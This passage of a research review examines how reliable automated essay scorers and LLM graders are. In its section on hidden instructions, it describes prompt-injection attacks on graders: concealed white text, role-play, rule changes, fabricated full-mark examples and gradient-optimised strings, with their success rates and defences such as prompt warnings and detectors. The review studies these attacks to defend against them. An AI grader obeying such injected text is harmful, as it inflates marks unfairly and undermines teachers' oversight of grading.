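This study doesn't prove that LLMs have solved the duplication problem. Even a doubled answer was shorter than most essays, and a repeated passage may be easier to spot in 107 words than in 800. The test also doesn't measure writing, and its criteria give no credit for development. Essay rubrics do, and a grader could mistake extra text for development.

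The design of the scorer may matter more than the language model inside it. If the model checks whether an answer proposes a way to resolve a conflict, repeating the proposal gives it nothing new to find. A grader that gives an essay one overall score lacks this protection. Asking the same GPT-5 models to give each of the same 545 answers a single overall score would help show whether the scorer's design or the language model explains the result.

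*HoWToBench* (2026) offers some support for the idea that an evaluator's design affects its robustness. Its structured LLM evaluator, Tree of Writing, lowered the scores of 50 texts when the researchers dropped passages, repeated paragraphs or changed the genre, while a simpler LLM evaluator was vulnerable to the same changes. However, the sample was small, and language models had written all the texts.

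Walsh and Ivan disclose that they work for Acuity Insights, the company that administers the test. They reported the stock phrase's effect, which counts in their favour, but they tested only one scorer, their own, on one test. They also warn that less capable models may not handle spelling errors as well.

### Informal and non-native wording

Other evidence suggests that LLM graders can react too much to wording. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote 20 argumentative essays, 20 mathematics answers and 20 programming answers. They rewrote each text in three ways, trying to keep its content the same, and had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B grade all the versions from 1 to 10. They told the models not to penalise grammar, spelling, style, informal language or non-standard English.

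| Change to the essays | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Grammar errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |

All six drops were statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, no drop exceeded 0.40 points and only one was significant. A plausible reason is that a solution to an equation can be right however the student words it, while an argumentative essay has no answer to check, so a grader told to judge "content correctness" has little to judge besides the wording.

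Jadhav and colleagues report that Llama lowered scores for informal language by 1.90 points, or 21% of the scale, compared with about 5% for Walsh and Ivan's simplest rewording. The corresponding d of 4.25 is far larger than any in Walsh and Ivan's study, but comparing the two studies by d is misleading because the standard deviation here is only about 0.45 points (1.90 divided by 4.25). The gap as a share of the scale is still large, though the evidence is thin. Jadhav and colleagues wrote all 20 essays themselves, and no independent rater checked whether turning a formal argument into slang had also made it less convincing.

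In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, paraphrasing short science answers had almost no effect on Qwen 2.5's agreement with the original marks, but typos and filler words reduced it.

Two larger studies of real essays are consistent with these results, but they only compare scores, so they can't show what caused them. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (May 2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology essays by undergraduates. All three gave higher marks to essays that were longer, used a wider vocabulary and had more complex sentences, in a way that human examiners did not. Mathew and colleagues found that their models were harsher than people on longer essays with minor language errors and more generous to short, undeveloped ones. As with Nguyen and colleagues' small models, too narrow a spread of scores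 could explain part of that pattern.

### Irrelevant, harmful and false content

Walsh and Ivan's off-topic results are the clearest sign that an LLM-based scorer can respond to an answer's content. Qwen 2.5 was more lenient in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*. It rarely accepted constant text such as "I don't know", but given five labels to choose from, it often marked irrelevant answers as partially correct. Answers that discuss the right subject without addressing the question are harder to reject than empty ones, and students write them far more often.

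Kim, Kang and Kim (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Differentiate Harmful from Argumentative Essays?*, compared 190 essays that promote discrimination, hatred or immoral conduct with 100 ordinary argumentative ones. On a scale of 1 to 6, four neural scorers trained on human marks all scored the harmful essays higher on average than the ordinary ones, by 0.04 to 0.51 points. Four small LLM graders scored them 0.92 to 1.84 points lower.

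Adding a rubric did not consistently make the LLMs worse at distinguishing harmful essays from ordinary ones. Kim and colleagues warn that it raised the harmful essays' scores with three of the four LLMs, but it also raised the ordinary essays' scores with all four. The gap between the two groups' scores narrowed with Qwen2 (from 0.92 to 0.69) and Mistral (from 1.54 to 0.89) but widened with both versions of Llama.

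These graders plainly reacted to content. But Kim and colleagues attribute the reaction to the models' safety training, and a model trained to avoid hate speech may still miss a weak argument or an invented statistic. The harmful essays were also not edited copies of the ordinary ones, so the two sets may have differed in quality. Many writing rubrics have no criterion for the morality of a position, and the people who set the test should decide whether a well-argued but repugnant essay loses marks.

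The closest evidence on false reasoning comes from outside essay scoring. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) gave LLM graders a marking scheme, a verified solution and a sample evaluation, and had them mark attempts at olympiad mathematics problems. O3-mini and Claude 3.7 often awarded points for incorrect or unjustified steps and inflated scores by a factor of up to 22. O4-mini came much closer to the human marks. All three are now old models. Essay grading is also harder in one respect, because the grader has no verified list of the facts a student might get wrong.

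Small models can fail on much simpler contrasts. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B judged 493 pairs of chatbot responses, where one response satisfied a criterion and the other violated it. Its verdict changed in the right direction for 37.7% of pairs and in the wrong direction for 17.8%, and stayed the same for the rest.

### Differences between models and versions

In Wang and colleagues' table, LLM graders differ in how much they reward more complex language, with gains ranging from 0.27 to 1.19 points. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured a more basic difference, severity, by having 12 models score 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on average. All 12 models' correlations with human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56, so choosing a model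 by its correlation would not have revealed this difference in severity.

A constant difference in severity does not distort a test of edits if the same model scores both versions of each essay, but a change of model between the two scorings can. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that severity shifted in every pair, by up to 133 points, or 13% of the scale. In Walsh and Ivan's study, duplicating an answer moved scores by only 7% of that study's scale. An auditor who scored the originals before an upgrade and the altered essays after it could easily mistake the effect of the upgrade for an effect of the edits.

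Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, and Sunkavalli estimates that detecting the smallest shift would have taken about 100 essays. It is not always possible to keep using the old model. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the 12 models in the study, became unavailable after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones.

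## Trials of hidden instructions in student work

Unlike controlled edits, which change the writing being graded, prompt injection is an attempt to change the grading task itself, usually by adding an instruction to the essay about what score the model should give.

### Instructions and essay in one input

A scorer fine-tuned from a transformer such as BERT can only turn text into a number. If a student adds a command to an essay, it may shift the score as any other added sentence might, but the scorer can't carry it out. An LLM grader follows instructions, and it receives them in the same prompt as the student's text. Labels can mark where the essay begins and ends, but they don't guarantee that the model will treat the text between them only as material to grade.

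A student can leave an injected instruction visible or conceal it from the teacher with white letters on a white page or extremely small type. This formatting disappears when software extracts the plain text from the file, so a model that receives only the extracted text gets the same input whether the instruction was visible or concealed.

Hidden instructions also appear outside schools. Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* describes 17 scientific preprints with concealed instructions to AI reviewers, and Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* describes a search for similar text in 200,000 résumés. Funk (2026) reports in *History Professor Sneaks Hidden Text Into Assignment* that some teachers hide text in an exam question to catch students who paste it into a chatbot, but this practice is unrelated to how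 a grader scores.

Researchers have tested several classes of injection against graders:

| Class | What the added text does |
|---|---|
| Direct command | Tells the grader to give a particular score |
| Changed rules | Supplies a new rubric, reference answer or question |
| Role-play | Gives the grader a role in which every answer passes |
| Extra task | Adds an easy second assignment and makes its score count |
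| Fabricated examples | Shows many invented answers that received full marks |
| Optimised text | Uses wording that a program found by trial and error |

### A course where nearly half the students tried it

The best-documented case of students doing this comes from a generative AI course at National Taiwan University in spring 2024, described in *Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator* (Chiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 Turbo graded six assignments for 1,028 students, who ran the grader themselves, up to about 80 times per assignment, and handed in the result they liked best. Of the 838 who agreed to share their survey answers, 47% had tried to manipulate the grader.

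That figure probably overstates how common the practice is elsewhere. The course was about generative AI, and its teachers considered manipulation useful to learn about, so they did not forbid it. Even within the course, 51% of the engineering and computer science students tried it, compared with 27% of the liberal arts students.

Chiang and colleagues took five of the manipulated submissions, all from an essay assignment marked out of 10, and graded each one 20 times. One submission, which added a new marking rule, scored 3.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.8. These figures are consistent with a score of 10 about 36% of the time and 0 otherwise. At that rate, a student who had it graded five times would have had an 89% chance of getting at least one 10 (1 − 0.64⁵). Two other submissions worked every time, and one of them received 94 points out of 10.

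Some of these failures came from the software around the model, which searched the model's reply for a score in a fixed format. With one submission, the model sometimes repeated the student's text in its reply, and the software mistook the score the student had asked for for the model's own. A check that scores lay between 0 and 10 would have rejected the score of 94.

The grading prompt already ended with a warning to disregard any changes to the criteria. The teaching team strengthened its prompts for later assignments, but students reported that the grader was still easy to fool.

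Checking submissions after grading seemed to work better. The team gave GPT-4 each submission with its grading result and asked whether the student had tried to manipulate the score. It flagged about 44% of students on the essay assignment, the same share who admitted trying. The match is encouraging, but the students GPT-4 flagged may not be the ones who tried.

### Estonian school essays

In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues added the same forceful instruction to the end of each of 100 ninth-grade essays, randomly sampled from a national trial exam. GPT-4.1 then graded the essays with a prompt that had no protection against injected instructions. It scored nine criteria separately, from 0 to 3 each, for a maximum of 27 points.

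The added instruction raised scores by an average of 6.43 points, with gains ranging from 2 to 16. For comparison, GPT-4.1's scores for unaltered ninth-grade essays differed from the average of two human raters by a mean of 2.94 points. Its scores for the whole year group averaged about 17.8. If the sample was typical, an average essay was therefore about 9.2 points below the maximum, and the instruction added 70% of that difference.

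Random variation between gradings can't explain why all 100 essays gained at least 2 points. But Karjus and colleagues call the study a small investigation, "not a systematic analysis". It used one instruction and one model, which is now old. They propose that people remain responsible for final grades, and they expect a human marker to notice most injections.

### Concealed text in exam answers

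In *When AI Is Fooled*, Milani and colleagues (2025) tested instructions hidden in 32 real answers from a business exam at Hong Kong Baptist University. The instructions were in white or very small text, which a marker looking only at the page would probably miss. Six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, graded the answers from 0 to 12. The instruction asked for either a pass (at least 4 points) or a top grade (at least 9), and an attack counted as successful only if the grade reached that target.

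| How the teacher graded | Target | Attacks that succeeded | Mean gain (range across chatbots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | Pass | 100% | 1.4 to 2.3 points |
| One answer at a time | Top grade | 100% | 3.8 to 5.6 points |
| All answers together | Top grade | 9% to 63% | 0.4 to 2.0 points |

In the table, manipulated answers gained less when the chatbots graded answers together, although Milani and colleagues conclude that grading together can amplify the bias. Part of the difference may come from the starting grades, because the chatbots were more lenient when they graded answers as a group, which left less room for a gain. Grading together also puts one student's instruction in the same conversation as everyone else's answers, where it could affect their grades too.

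The 100% success rate is partly due to preparation. The researchers refined the wording in advance on the same kinds of chatbots and added instructions to justify the grade and not mention the request. A student would seldom be able to test wording on a school's own grader beforehand.

### Three attacks on five graders

*Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Automatic Grading Systems* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, June 2026) is the broadest comparison of graders. It covers 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student answers to each. The imagined attacker knows neither the questions nor the rubric, so the same added text has to work on every question.

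Li and colleagues tested three types of attack:

- **Handwritten instructions.** The researchers wrote five short texts, which included direct commands, changed rules and role-play.
- **Refined instructions.** A language model wrote an instruction, saw how it changed the scores that Gemini 3 Flash gave to practice answers, and revised it over several rounds.
- **Fabricated examples.** The researchers placed 32 invented grading examples before the student's answer, all with full marks. In the one they print, the answer is blank, but the explanation praises its technical detail.

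The fabricated examples exploit the common practice of including real marked answers in an LLM grader's prompt to show the expected standard.

On average, attacks raised the score 56.9% of the time. Fabricated examples worked best overall, and refined instructions were the weakest and least consistent. The researchers think refinement failed because the attacking model couldn't learn from a score alone why its last attempt didn't work.

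The effect of the instructions varied greatly between graders. Handwritten instructions raised every score from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, by an average of 40 to 83% of the score range, depending on the data set. They raised 84 to 91% of Gemini 3 Flash's scores. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, handwritten and refined instructions each succeeded less than 10% of the time on every data set, and in some conditions the average score fell.

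Fabricated examples, however, raised between 20% and 72% of Claude's scores. This is probably because they look much like examples a teacher might have supplied and contain no commands, so a model trained to ignore commands in submitted text would not ignore them.

This attack is also the least practical for a student. The explanation in the printed example has more than 70 words, so 32 such examples would add a couple of thousand words to a short answer. A length limit on the extracted text should block most attempts, even concealed ones, but Li and colleagues did not test this defense.

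### What a success rate counts

Li and colleagues count any rise in score as a success. But an LLM grader can give the same answer different scores on different occasions, so some scores would rise without any attack. If the two gradings are independent and follow the same pattern, a rise is as likely as a fall, and

$$P(\text{rise}) = \frac{1 - P(\text{same score})}{2}$$

Suppose a grader gives an answer a score of 2 in 80% of gradings, and scores of 1 and 3 in 10% each. Two gradings agree with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66, so the second is higher in 17% of cases. The researchers graded each answer five times to reduce the effect of chance. Comparing the averages of five gradings would make ties rarer, and about 35% of unaltered answers would appear to improve. Calculating a success rate for each round of grading and then averaging the rates would keep the figure at 17%.

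These percentages come from a hypothetical grader, and a more consistent one would raise fewer scores by chance. Claude's rates of under 10% suggest that its scores vary less. Grading the unaltered answers again and comparing the two sets of scores would show each model's real chance rate, which the published success rates do not subtract.

Mean gains help to separate real effects from noise, because random rises and falls cancel out. The next table gives both measures for graders defended by either a warning in the grading prompt or a separate detection model called PIGuard. The number in brackets is the mean change as a percentage of the score range.

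| Grader | Defence | Handwritten | Refined | Fabricated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Warning | 54% (+10.5) | 41% (+5.3) | 73% (+11.9) |
| GPT-5 mini | Detector | 6% (+2.6) | 3% (+0.2) | 15% (+4.0) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Warning | 56% (+32.0) | 18% (+1.6) | 56% (+20.7) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Detector | 22% (+5.1) | 17% (+4.3) | 23% (+7.9) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Warning | 3% (−3.0) | 4% (−2.9) | 40% (+12.0) |
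| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Detector | 1% (+0.1) | 1% (−0.2) | 16% (+6.1) |
| Qwen3-4B | Warning | 23% (+3.8) | 26% (+6.6) | 84% (+40.0) |
| Qwen3-4B | Detector | 4% (+0.7) | 6% (+1.6) | 17% (+8.5) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Warning | 95% (+55.0) | 20% (−4.6) | 73% (+29.7) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Detector | 7% (+2.3) | 11% (+2.5) | 18% (+5.1) |

With a warning in place, refined instructions counted as successful on 20% of the answers Llama graded, but they lowered the average score it gave. Handwritten instructions had almost the same success rate with GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, but on a scale of 0 to 3 they raised the average score by about 1 point with Gemini and only about 0.3 with GPT-5 mini.

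Most of the large success rates are clearly real, since chance can't raise 95% of scores or produce an average gain of half the scale. Success rates around 20% with a mean score change near zero are doubtful.

### Warnings in the prompt

Li and colleagues tested four warnings to the grader. The first identified everything between two markers as untrusted student text. The second listed common tricks and instructed the grader to ignore them. The third, near the end of the prompt, restated that only the original rubric counted. The fourth combined the other three. The warnings changed scores for honest answers by less than 1% of the score range.

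Warnings also helped fairly little. Averaged over the 15 combinations of grader and attack in the table, they reduced the attack success rate from 56.9% to about 44%. Claude was the only grader whose average fell below 30%. Warnings did almost nothing to stop fabricated examples from working on Qwen3-4B.

The placement of a warning may matter. The researchers measured attention in Qwen3-4B, roughly how much weight the model gives each part of the prompt as it writes its reply. A warning placed before the student's text reduced attention to the injected instruction by 54.5%, while the two later warnings reduced it by 28% and 32%. The researchers suggest that an early warning affects how the model interprets the text that follows. However, attention is only an indirect guide to what determines a score, and they measured it in one small model.

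### Detectors that screen the submission

A detector screens each submission before grading and rejects it if it appears to contain an injection. One detector, PIGuard, reduced the average attack success rate to about 11%. It missed about 6% of the handwritten attacks, 12% of the refined ones and 22% of the fabricated examples. Another, built on an open model from OpenAI, missed only 4% of the handwritten attacks but 93% of the refined ones and 97% of the fabricated examples. It had apparently learned to recognise little beyond familiar attacks.

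PIGuard's detection rate varied by subject, which its averages don't show. In the tests with GPT-5 mini, it caught every handwritten attack in the short answers but missed a quarter of those in essays, possibly because one sentence is a smaller part of a longer text. It also missed almost half of the fabricated examples in earth science.

The researchers calculated the success rates with PIGuard on the generous assumption that a flagged answer would get the score it had received without the attack. A school would not have that score. It would have to remove the injected text and grade the rest, or ask a person to mark the answer, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this takes extra work.

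PIGuard flagged very few honest answers overall, but its published precision and recall imply a false alarm rate of about 1.4% on the artificial intelligence questions. If the errors were independent, about a quarter of honest students taking an exam with 20 such questions would have at least one answer flagged (1 − 0.986²⁰). A flag is therefore poor evidence of cheating by itself, but it is a reason for a person to read the answer.

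None of the attacks was designed to get past PIGuard. The refined instructions, for example, were adjusted only to raise scores from an undefended grader. Students who could submit practice work to a system with a detector might learn what it lets through.

### GradingAttack and a disputed measure

Four months earlier, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had asked seven open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to label answers as correct or incorrect. Their paper, *GradingAttack*, compared two main attacks. The first used the model's gradients to find a string of 20 tokens that pushed the model towards a chosen label, and it flipped 15 to 28% of labels on average, depending on the data set. The second, a role-play instruction, flipped 38 to 49%. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the role-play instruction worked at least 98% of the time on each of the five data sets.

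*GradingAttack* counts how often the model gives the label the attacker wanted, and separately reports how many wrong answers the attack got marked correct. The June paper is therefore not quite accurate when it objects that this work measures success only by lost grading accuracy, although students want higher marks. But the objection is partly right, because the main success rate also includes correct answers that the attack got marked wrong, which no student would want.

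The team included both directions because it was interested in camouflage. If an attack flips some labels up and others down, overall accuracy may hardly change, and a school that monitors only accuracy won't notice. To combine success with camouflage, the paper defines a score that, with its chosen settings, simplifies to

$$\text{CAS} = \frac{\sqrt{s}}{\pi\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}}$$

where $s$ is the success rate and $\rho$ is accuracy after the attack divided by accuracy before it, capped at 0.99. An attack that flips 10% of labels and keeps 99% of the original accuracy scores about 1.0. So does one that flips 90% and keeps 90% of the accuracy. The formula also treats $\rho$ and $1-\rho$ alike, so an attack that destroyed 99% of the grader's accuracy would get as much credit for camouflage as one that preserved 99%. A high value therefore doesn't guarantee that an attack is hard to notice.

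*GradingAttack* got its best results by adding text at the end of the whole grading prompt, where a student normally can't write. On one set of Chinese college entrance questions, the role-play instruction succeeded 49% of the time when placed there and 15 to 30% of the time when placed next to the student's answer. The 20-token attack also requires access to the model's internals. Language models wrote the answers in four of the five data sets, so the results are weak evidence about real students' work.

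### Larger and newer graders

Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *This is an Excellent Paper*, tested more capable models in about 40,000 gradings. They used 72 student papers and 72 much longer research papers. Each model graded every paper ten times without an injection and ten times with each of six versions of the injection, which differed in length (a sentence or a long paragraph) and position (beginning, middle or end). Scores ran from 0 to 10.

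Across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, injections raised scores by an average of 2.6% of the scale, or about a quarter of a point. Scores from Claude and GPT-5.2 barely changed. Gemini's scores rose by more than a point on the research papers when the long instruction came at the beginning or in the middle, but not at the end. Scores from GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, rose by almost 2 points on average, with the largest increases from long instructions at the end. Testing only one position could therefore miss a model's weakness.

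These results fit with the higher success rates in the June trial, which used GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, smaller and cheaper versions of such models. Schools that grade thousands of essays have a financial reason to choose these versions, which are also easier to manipulate.

A grader that ignores an injection seldom reports it. The three more capable models mentioned the injected text in only 1.4% of gradings, and Claude did so in 0.1%. A teacher who relied on the grader's comments would almost never learn that a student had tried to cheat. Wanjura and colleagues recommend that a separate model review the submissions and gradings when the stakes are high.

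The low figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 come from tests that used only plain instructions, so they may not hold for attacks that use fabricated examples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also resisted plain instructions in the June trial but still gave higher scores after fabricated examples.

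## Scores given to essays written by language models

A student can also get a high mark without hiding any instructions, by handing in an essay written by a language model. Such an essay tests a scorer even though nobody has altered it. A language model can produce the features that scorers treat as signs of quality, such as correct spelling and long words, with or without good reasoning, so a scorer's marks may differ from those of human readers. A filter for nonsense won't catch the essay because, unlike BABEL's gibberish, it makes sense.

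Some studies compare the marks that one scorer gives to machine-written and student essays. If the machine-written essays get higher marks, they may be better essays, so the gap alone doesn't prove a scoring error. In *AI, write an essay for me* (2023), for example, teachers rated ChatGPT's argumentative essays above students' essays. To find an error, researchers have to compare a scorer's marks with human marks for the same machine-written essays.

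### Ten models' essays on two GRE questions

Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, had ten language models answer two questions from the GRE writing test. One was about funding research with unclear consequences, and the other was about whether a society's major cities reveal its character. They asked for about 500 words, a typical length for GRE essays, and collected 100 essays per question from each model. Professional GRE raters scored all 2,000 essays from 0 to 6 without knowing that a language model had written them. E-rater then scored the same essays.

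| Model | Human mean | E-rater mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | +0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.42 | 5.00 | +0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | +0.79 |
| Bard | 4.02 | 4.71 | +0.69 |
| Vicuna | 3.88 | 4.55 | +0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.85 | 4.53 | +0.68 |
| Koala | 3.79 | 4.45 | +0.66 |
| Llama 1 | 1.82 | 4.04 | +2.22 |

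E-rater gave every model's essays a higher average than the human raters did. Excluding Llama 1, the average difference is 0.61 points, about two-thirds of the standard deviation that ETS found among ordinary GRE essays. The models rank in the same order under e-rater and the human raters, except for the top two, so a correlation between the two sets of averages would not show that e-rater's scores were higher.

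In the extreme case, Llama 1, human raters gave 78% of the essays a 2 or lower, while e-rater gave 78.5% a 4 or higher. Under the GRE's scoring guide, an essay with a 2 largely disregards the task or has serious weaknesses in analysis. E-rater therefore overrated plainly bad essays as well as polished ones.

The paper gives no human and e-rater scores for student essays on the same two questions. ETS built e-rater to match human raters on student writing, so the difference should normally be small, but these raters may have been stricter than usual. Each model's essays on a given question also resembled each other, so a rater who had read several might have found the next one formulaic. This similarity can't explain the result for Llama 1, whose essays varied the most.

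Raters may also have guessed that a machine was involved. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that university admissions staff gave markedly lower scores to essays they considered very likely to be AI-written. Prejudice may not explain all of the lower scores, because weak writing may also make raters suspicious. Still, a study that tells its raters which essays a machine wrote can't treat their scores as a neutral standard.

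### The features behind the gap

E-rater's measurements show how the essays differed. For the error features, a value closer to zero means fewer errors. A discourse unit is a passage with one function, such as stating a main point. E-rater records the number and average length of these units as logarithms, which are converted back to ordinary numbers in the table.

| Feature | Students | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | Llama 1 |
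|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | −0.082 | −0.075 | −0.080 | −0.081 |
| Mechanics (punctuation, capitals) | −0.103 | −0.050 | −0.048 | −0.036 |
| Usage (articles, verb forms) | −0.076 | −0.035 | −0.059 | −0.041 |
| Style (repeated or unsuitable words) | −0.333 | −0.328 | −0.317 | −0.344 |
| Discourse units | 8.3 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 6.2 |
| Words per unit | 73 | 44 | 46 | 84 |
| Letters per word | 5.1 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 4.6 |

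Zhong and colleagues attribute the gap to "almost impeccable language usage" combined with shallow content. The features only partly support this. The models made fewer errors in mechanics and usage than the students, but the students' grammar was about as good as that of several models, and their style value was better than every model's except GPT-4o's and Gemini's. Length is probably not the cause, since student essays had about 600 words and GPT-4o's about 520, estimated by multiplying the number of units by their length.

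E-rater's "development" feature is the average length of the units, and a higher value counts as better. Llama 1 has the highest value, although human raters liked its essays least. Evidently a rambling passage can count as well developed, which may help explain e-rater's generous scores. The paper doesn't report the feature's weight.

In *AI-assisted Writing* (June 2026), Hao, a member of the team and a director of research at ETS, argues that e-rater inflates these scores because its weights were derived from student essays, in which good language and good reasoning usually go together. Hao doesn't consider this a flaw in e-rater, since its developers assumed that people would write the essays. The argument is plausible. Separate marks for reasoning and language would test it directly, but the GRE raters gave each essay only one overall score.

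### Trained scorers and the effect of adjusting for length

In *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation*, Bevilacqua, Oketch and colleagues (2023) trained seven scorers on student essays from ASAP and a Cambridge exam for English learners, then used them to score 1,537 essays by GPT-3.5 on the same questions. GPT's essays tended to be longer, so the researchers statistically adjusted the comparison for length.

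| Type of scorer | Essays with higher scores after adjustment | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | Students' | About 10–15% |
| Neural networks trained from scratch | Students' | About 26–32% |
| BERT and RoBERTa | GPT-3.5's | About 10–15% |

GPT-4's essays produced the same pattern, though BERT and RoBERTa favoured them less strongly.

Adjusting for length changes the results a great deal. Before the adjustment, all three types of scorer typically gave the ASAP essays by GPT-3.5 higher marks than human raters gave the students' essays. The adjusted figures show how a scorer would mark essays of equal length, but a student who hands in a long machine-written essay gets the unadjusted mark.

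Bevilacqua and colleagues suggest that BERT and RoBERTa favour GPT's writing because they were trained on some of the same text as GPT. They also suggest that these two scorers may be better at identifying good essays. Both agreed with human raters more closely than the other five scorers did on student writing. The study has no human marks for the GPT essays, so it can't show which explanation is right. Its results don't contradict the e-rater result, because a feature-based scorer can give machine-written essays lower scores than student essays but still higher scores than a human rater would.

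### Machine-written essays under LLM graders

*Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (Oketch, Lalor and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with LLM graders. Five of the models tested appear in the next table as both writers and graders. Each row shows one grader's average scores on a scale of 0 to 1, and each column shows who wrote the essays.

| Grader | People's essays | GPT-4's | GPT-4o's | Llama 3 70B's | Qwen2.5-72B's | DeepSeek-R1's |
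|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.536 | 0.702 | 0.787 | 0.776 | 0.656 | 0.674 |
| GPT-4o | 0.472 | 0.638 | 0.696 | 0.708 | 0.669 | 0.627 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.520 | 0.670 | 0.675 | 0.702 | 0.484 | 0.626 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.535 | 0.657 | 0.674 | 0.700 | 0.724 | 0.676 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.507 | 0.624 | 0.614 | 0.605 | 0.608 | 0.597 |

In 24 of the 25 combinations, the machine-written essays scored higher than the human-written ones. The average gap ranged from 0.10 with DeepSeek-R1 to 0.20 with GPT-4o, equivalent to half a point to one point on a scale of 1 to 6. The human writers were school students and English learners, so their essays may well have deserved lower scores. Nobody marked the machine-written essays by hand.

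None of these three studies had human raters, trained scoring models and LLM graders all score the same machine-written essays. Of the three gaps reported, only e-rater's, about 0.6 points, measures disagreement with human raters, and nobody knows whether an LLM grader would have come closer to the GRE raters' scores.

### Do graders favour their own model family?

A student might gain an extra advantage if the school's LLM grader belongs to the same family as the chatbot the student used. The simplest test for this counts how often a model prefers its own text to another model's. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model might always prefer its own text to a much weaker model's because its own text is better.

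*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested whether language models prefer their own answers because those answers are better. It used questions with known answers and counted a model's preference for its own answer as harmful only if that answer was wrong. In many of the cases where a model preferred its own answer, that answer was better. Harmful preference persisted mainly on questions that the grading model had answered badly, and it decreased when the model reasoned for longer before giving a verdict. This method doesn't work for essays, which have no single correct answer.

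*Play Favorites* (2025) adjusts statistically for the quality of each text. After the adjustment, the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored their own text higher, and GPT and Claude graders tended to favour other models in their families. Two weaker Claude models showed almost no preference for their own text, and Llama 3 8B scored its own text lower. These models are now old, and the accuracy of the adjustment depends on how well quality was measured.

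A crossed design needs no separate measure of quality, because every grader marks every writer's work. If $s_{AB}$ is the average score that grader A gives writer B, then

$$\text{own-family preference} = (s_{AA} - s_{AB}) - (s_{BA} - s_{BB})$$

Differences in writing quality and grader strictness cancel out because a better writer gains equally with both graders and a stricter grader lowers both writers' scores equally. The remainder is the sum of the extra credit each grader gives to its own model family.

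Lin used this design with GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Luna graders gave Luna's answers 0.874 of full marks and Sonnet's 0.886, while Sonnet graders gave them 0.861 and 0.864. The formula gives (0.874 − 0.886) − (0.861 − 0.864), or −0.009, so there is no sign of own-family preference. Lin writes that each family scored the other's answers slightly higher, but the Sonnet graders scored Sonnet's answers 0.003 higher, a difference too small to matter.

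Lin cautions that the result covers one model per family and doesn't rule out the bias in general. The marking material may also explain much of the result, because most of the 24 questions had official answers, which leave a grader little room for personal preference. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that also process images, found that supplying reference answers significantly changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for its own text in most cases. Lin's free-form essays had no official answers, and the six sets of essays scored within 0.04 of each other. Without human markers, Lin couldn't tell whether the essays were equally good or the graders couldn't distinguish them.

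The table of five graders allows a rough check of whether models favour their own essays. Qwen2.5 gave its own essays 0.047 more on average than it gave the other models' essays, while the other four graders gave Qwen's essays 0.066 less. The sum, 0.113, is Qwen's apparent preference for its own writing. The same calculation gives 0.055 for Llama 3 and between −0.02 and 0.02 for the other three. The figures for Qwen and Llama 3 depend heavily on one odd result, Llama 3's score of 0.484 for Qwen's essays. Without that pairing, Qwen's figure falls to 0.07 and Llama 3's to 0.01, so only Qwen shows much sign of favouring its own essays.

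A crossed design cannot detect a preference that all the graders share. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes evidence that LLM graders favour text with low perplexity, regardless of who wrote it. Low perplexity means that a language model can easily predict the words. Replacing the grader with another company's model would not remove this bias. The bias would probably put students at a disadvantage, because Zhong and colleagues found, using GPT-2, that student essays had much higher perplexity than machine-written ones. Measuring the effect on marks would require blind human scores for both kinds of essay.

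### When the high mark is correct

A scorer that gives a machine-written essay a 5 has made no error if competent readers would also give it a 5. But the readers' own rubric may reward form. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, analysed marks that three students of Korean language and literature gave to 24 essays by language models and six by school students. The language models' essays averaged 71.8 out of 100 and the school students' essays 53.4.

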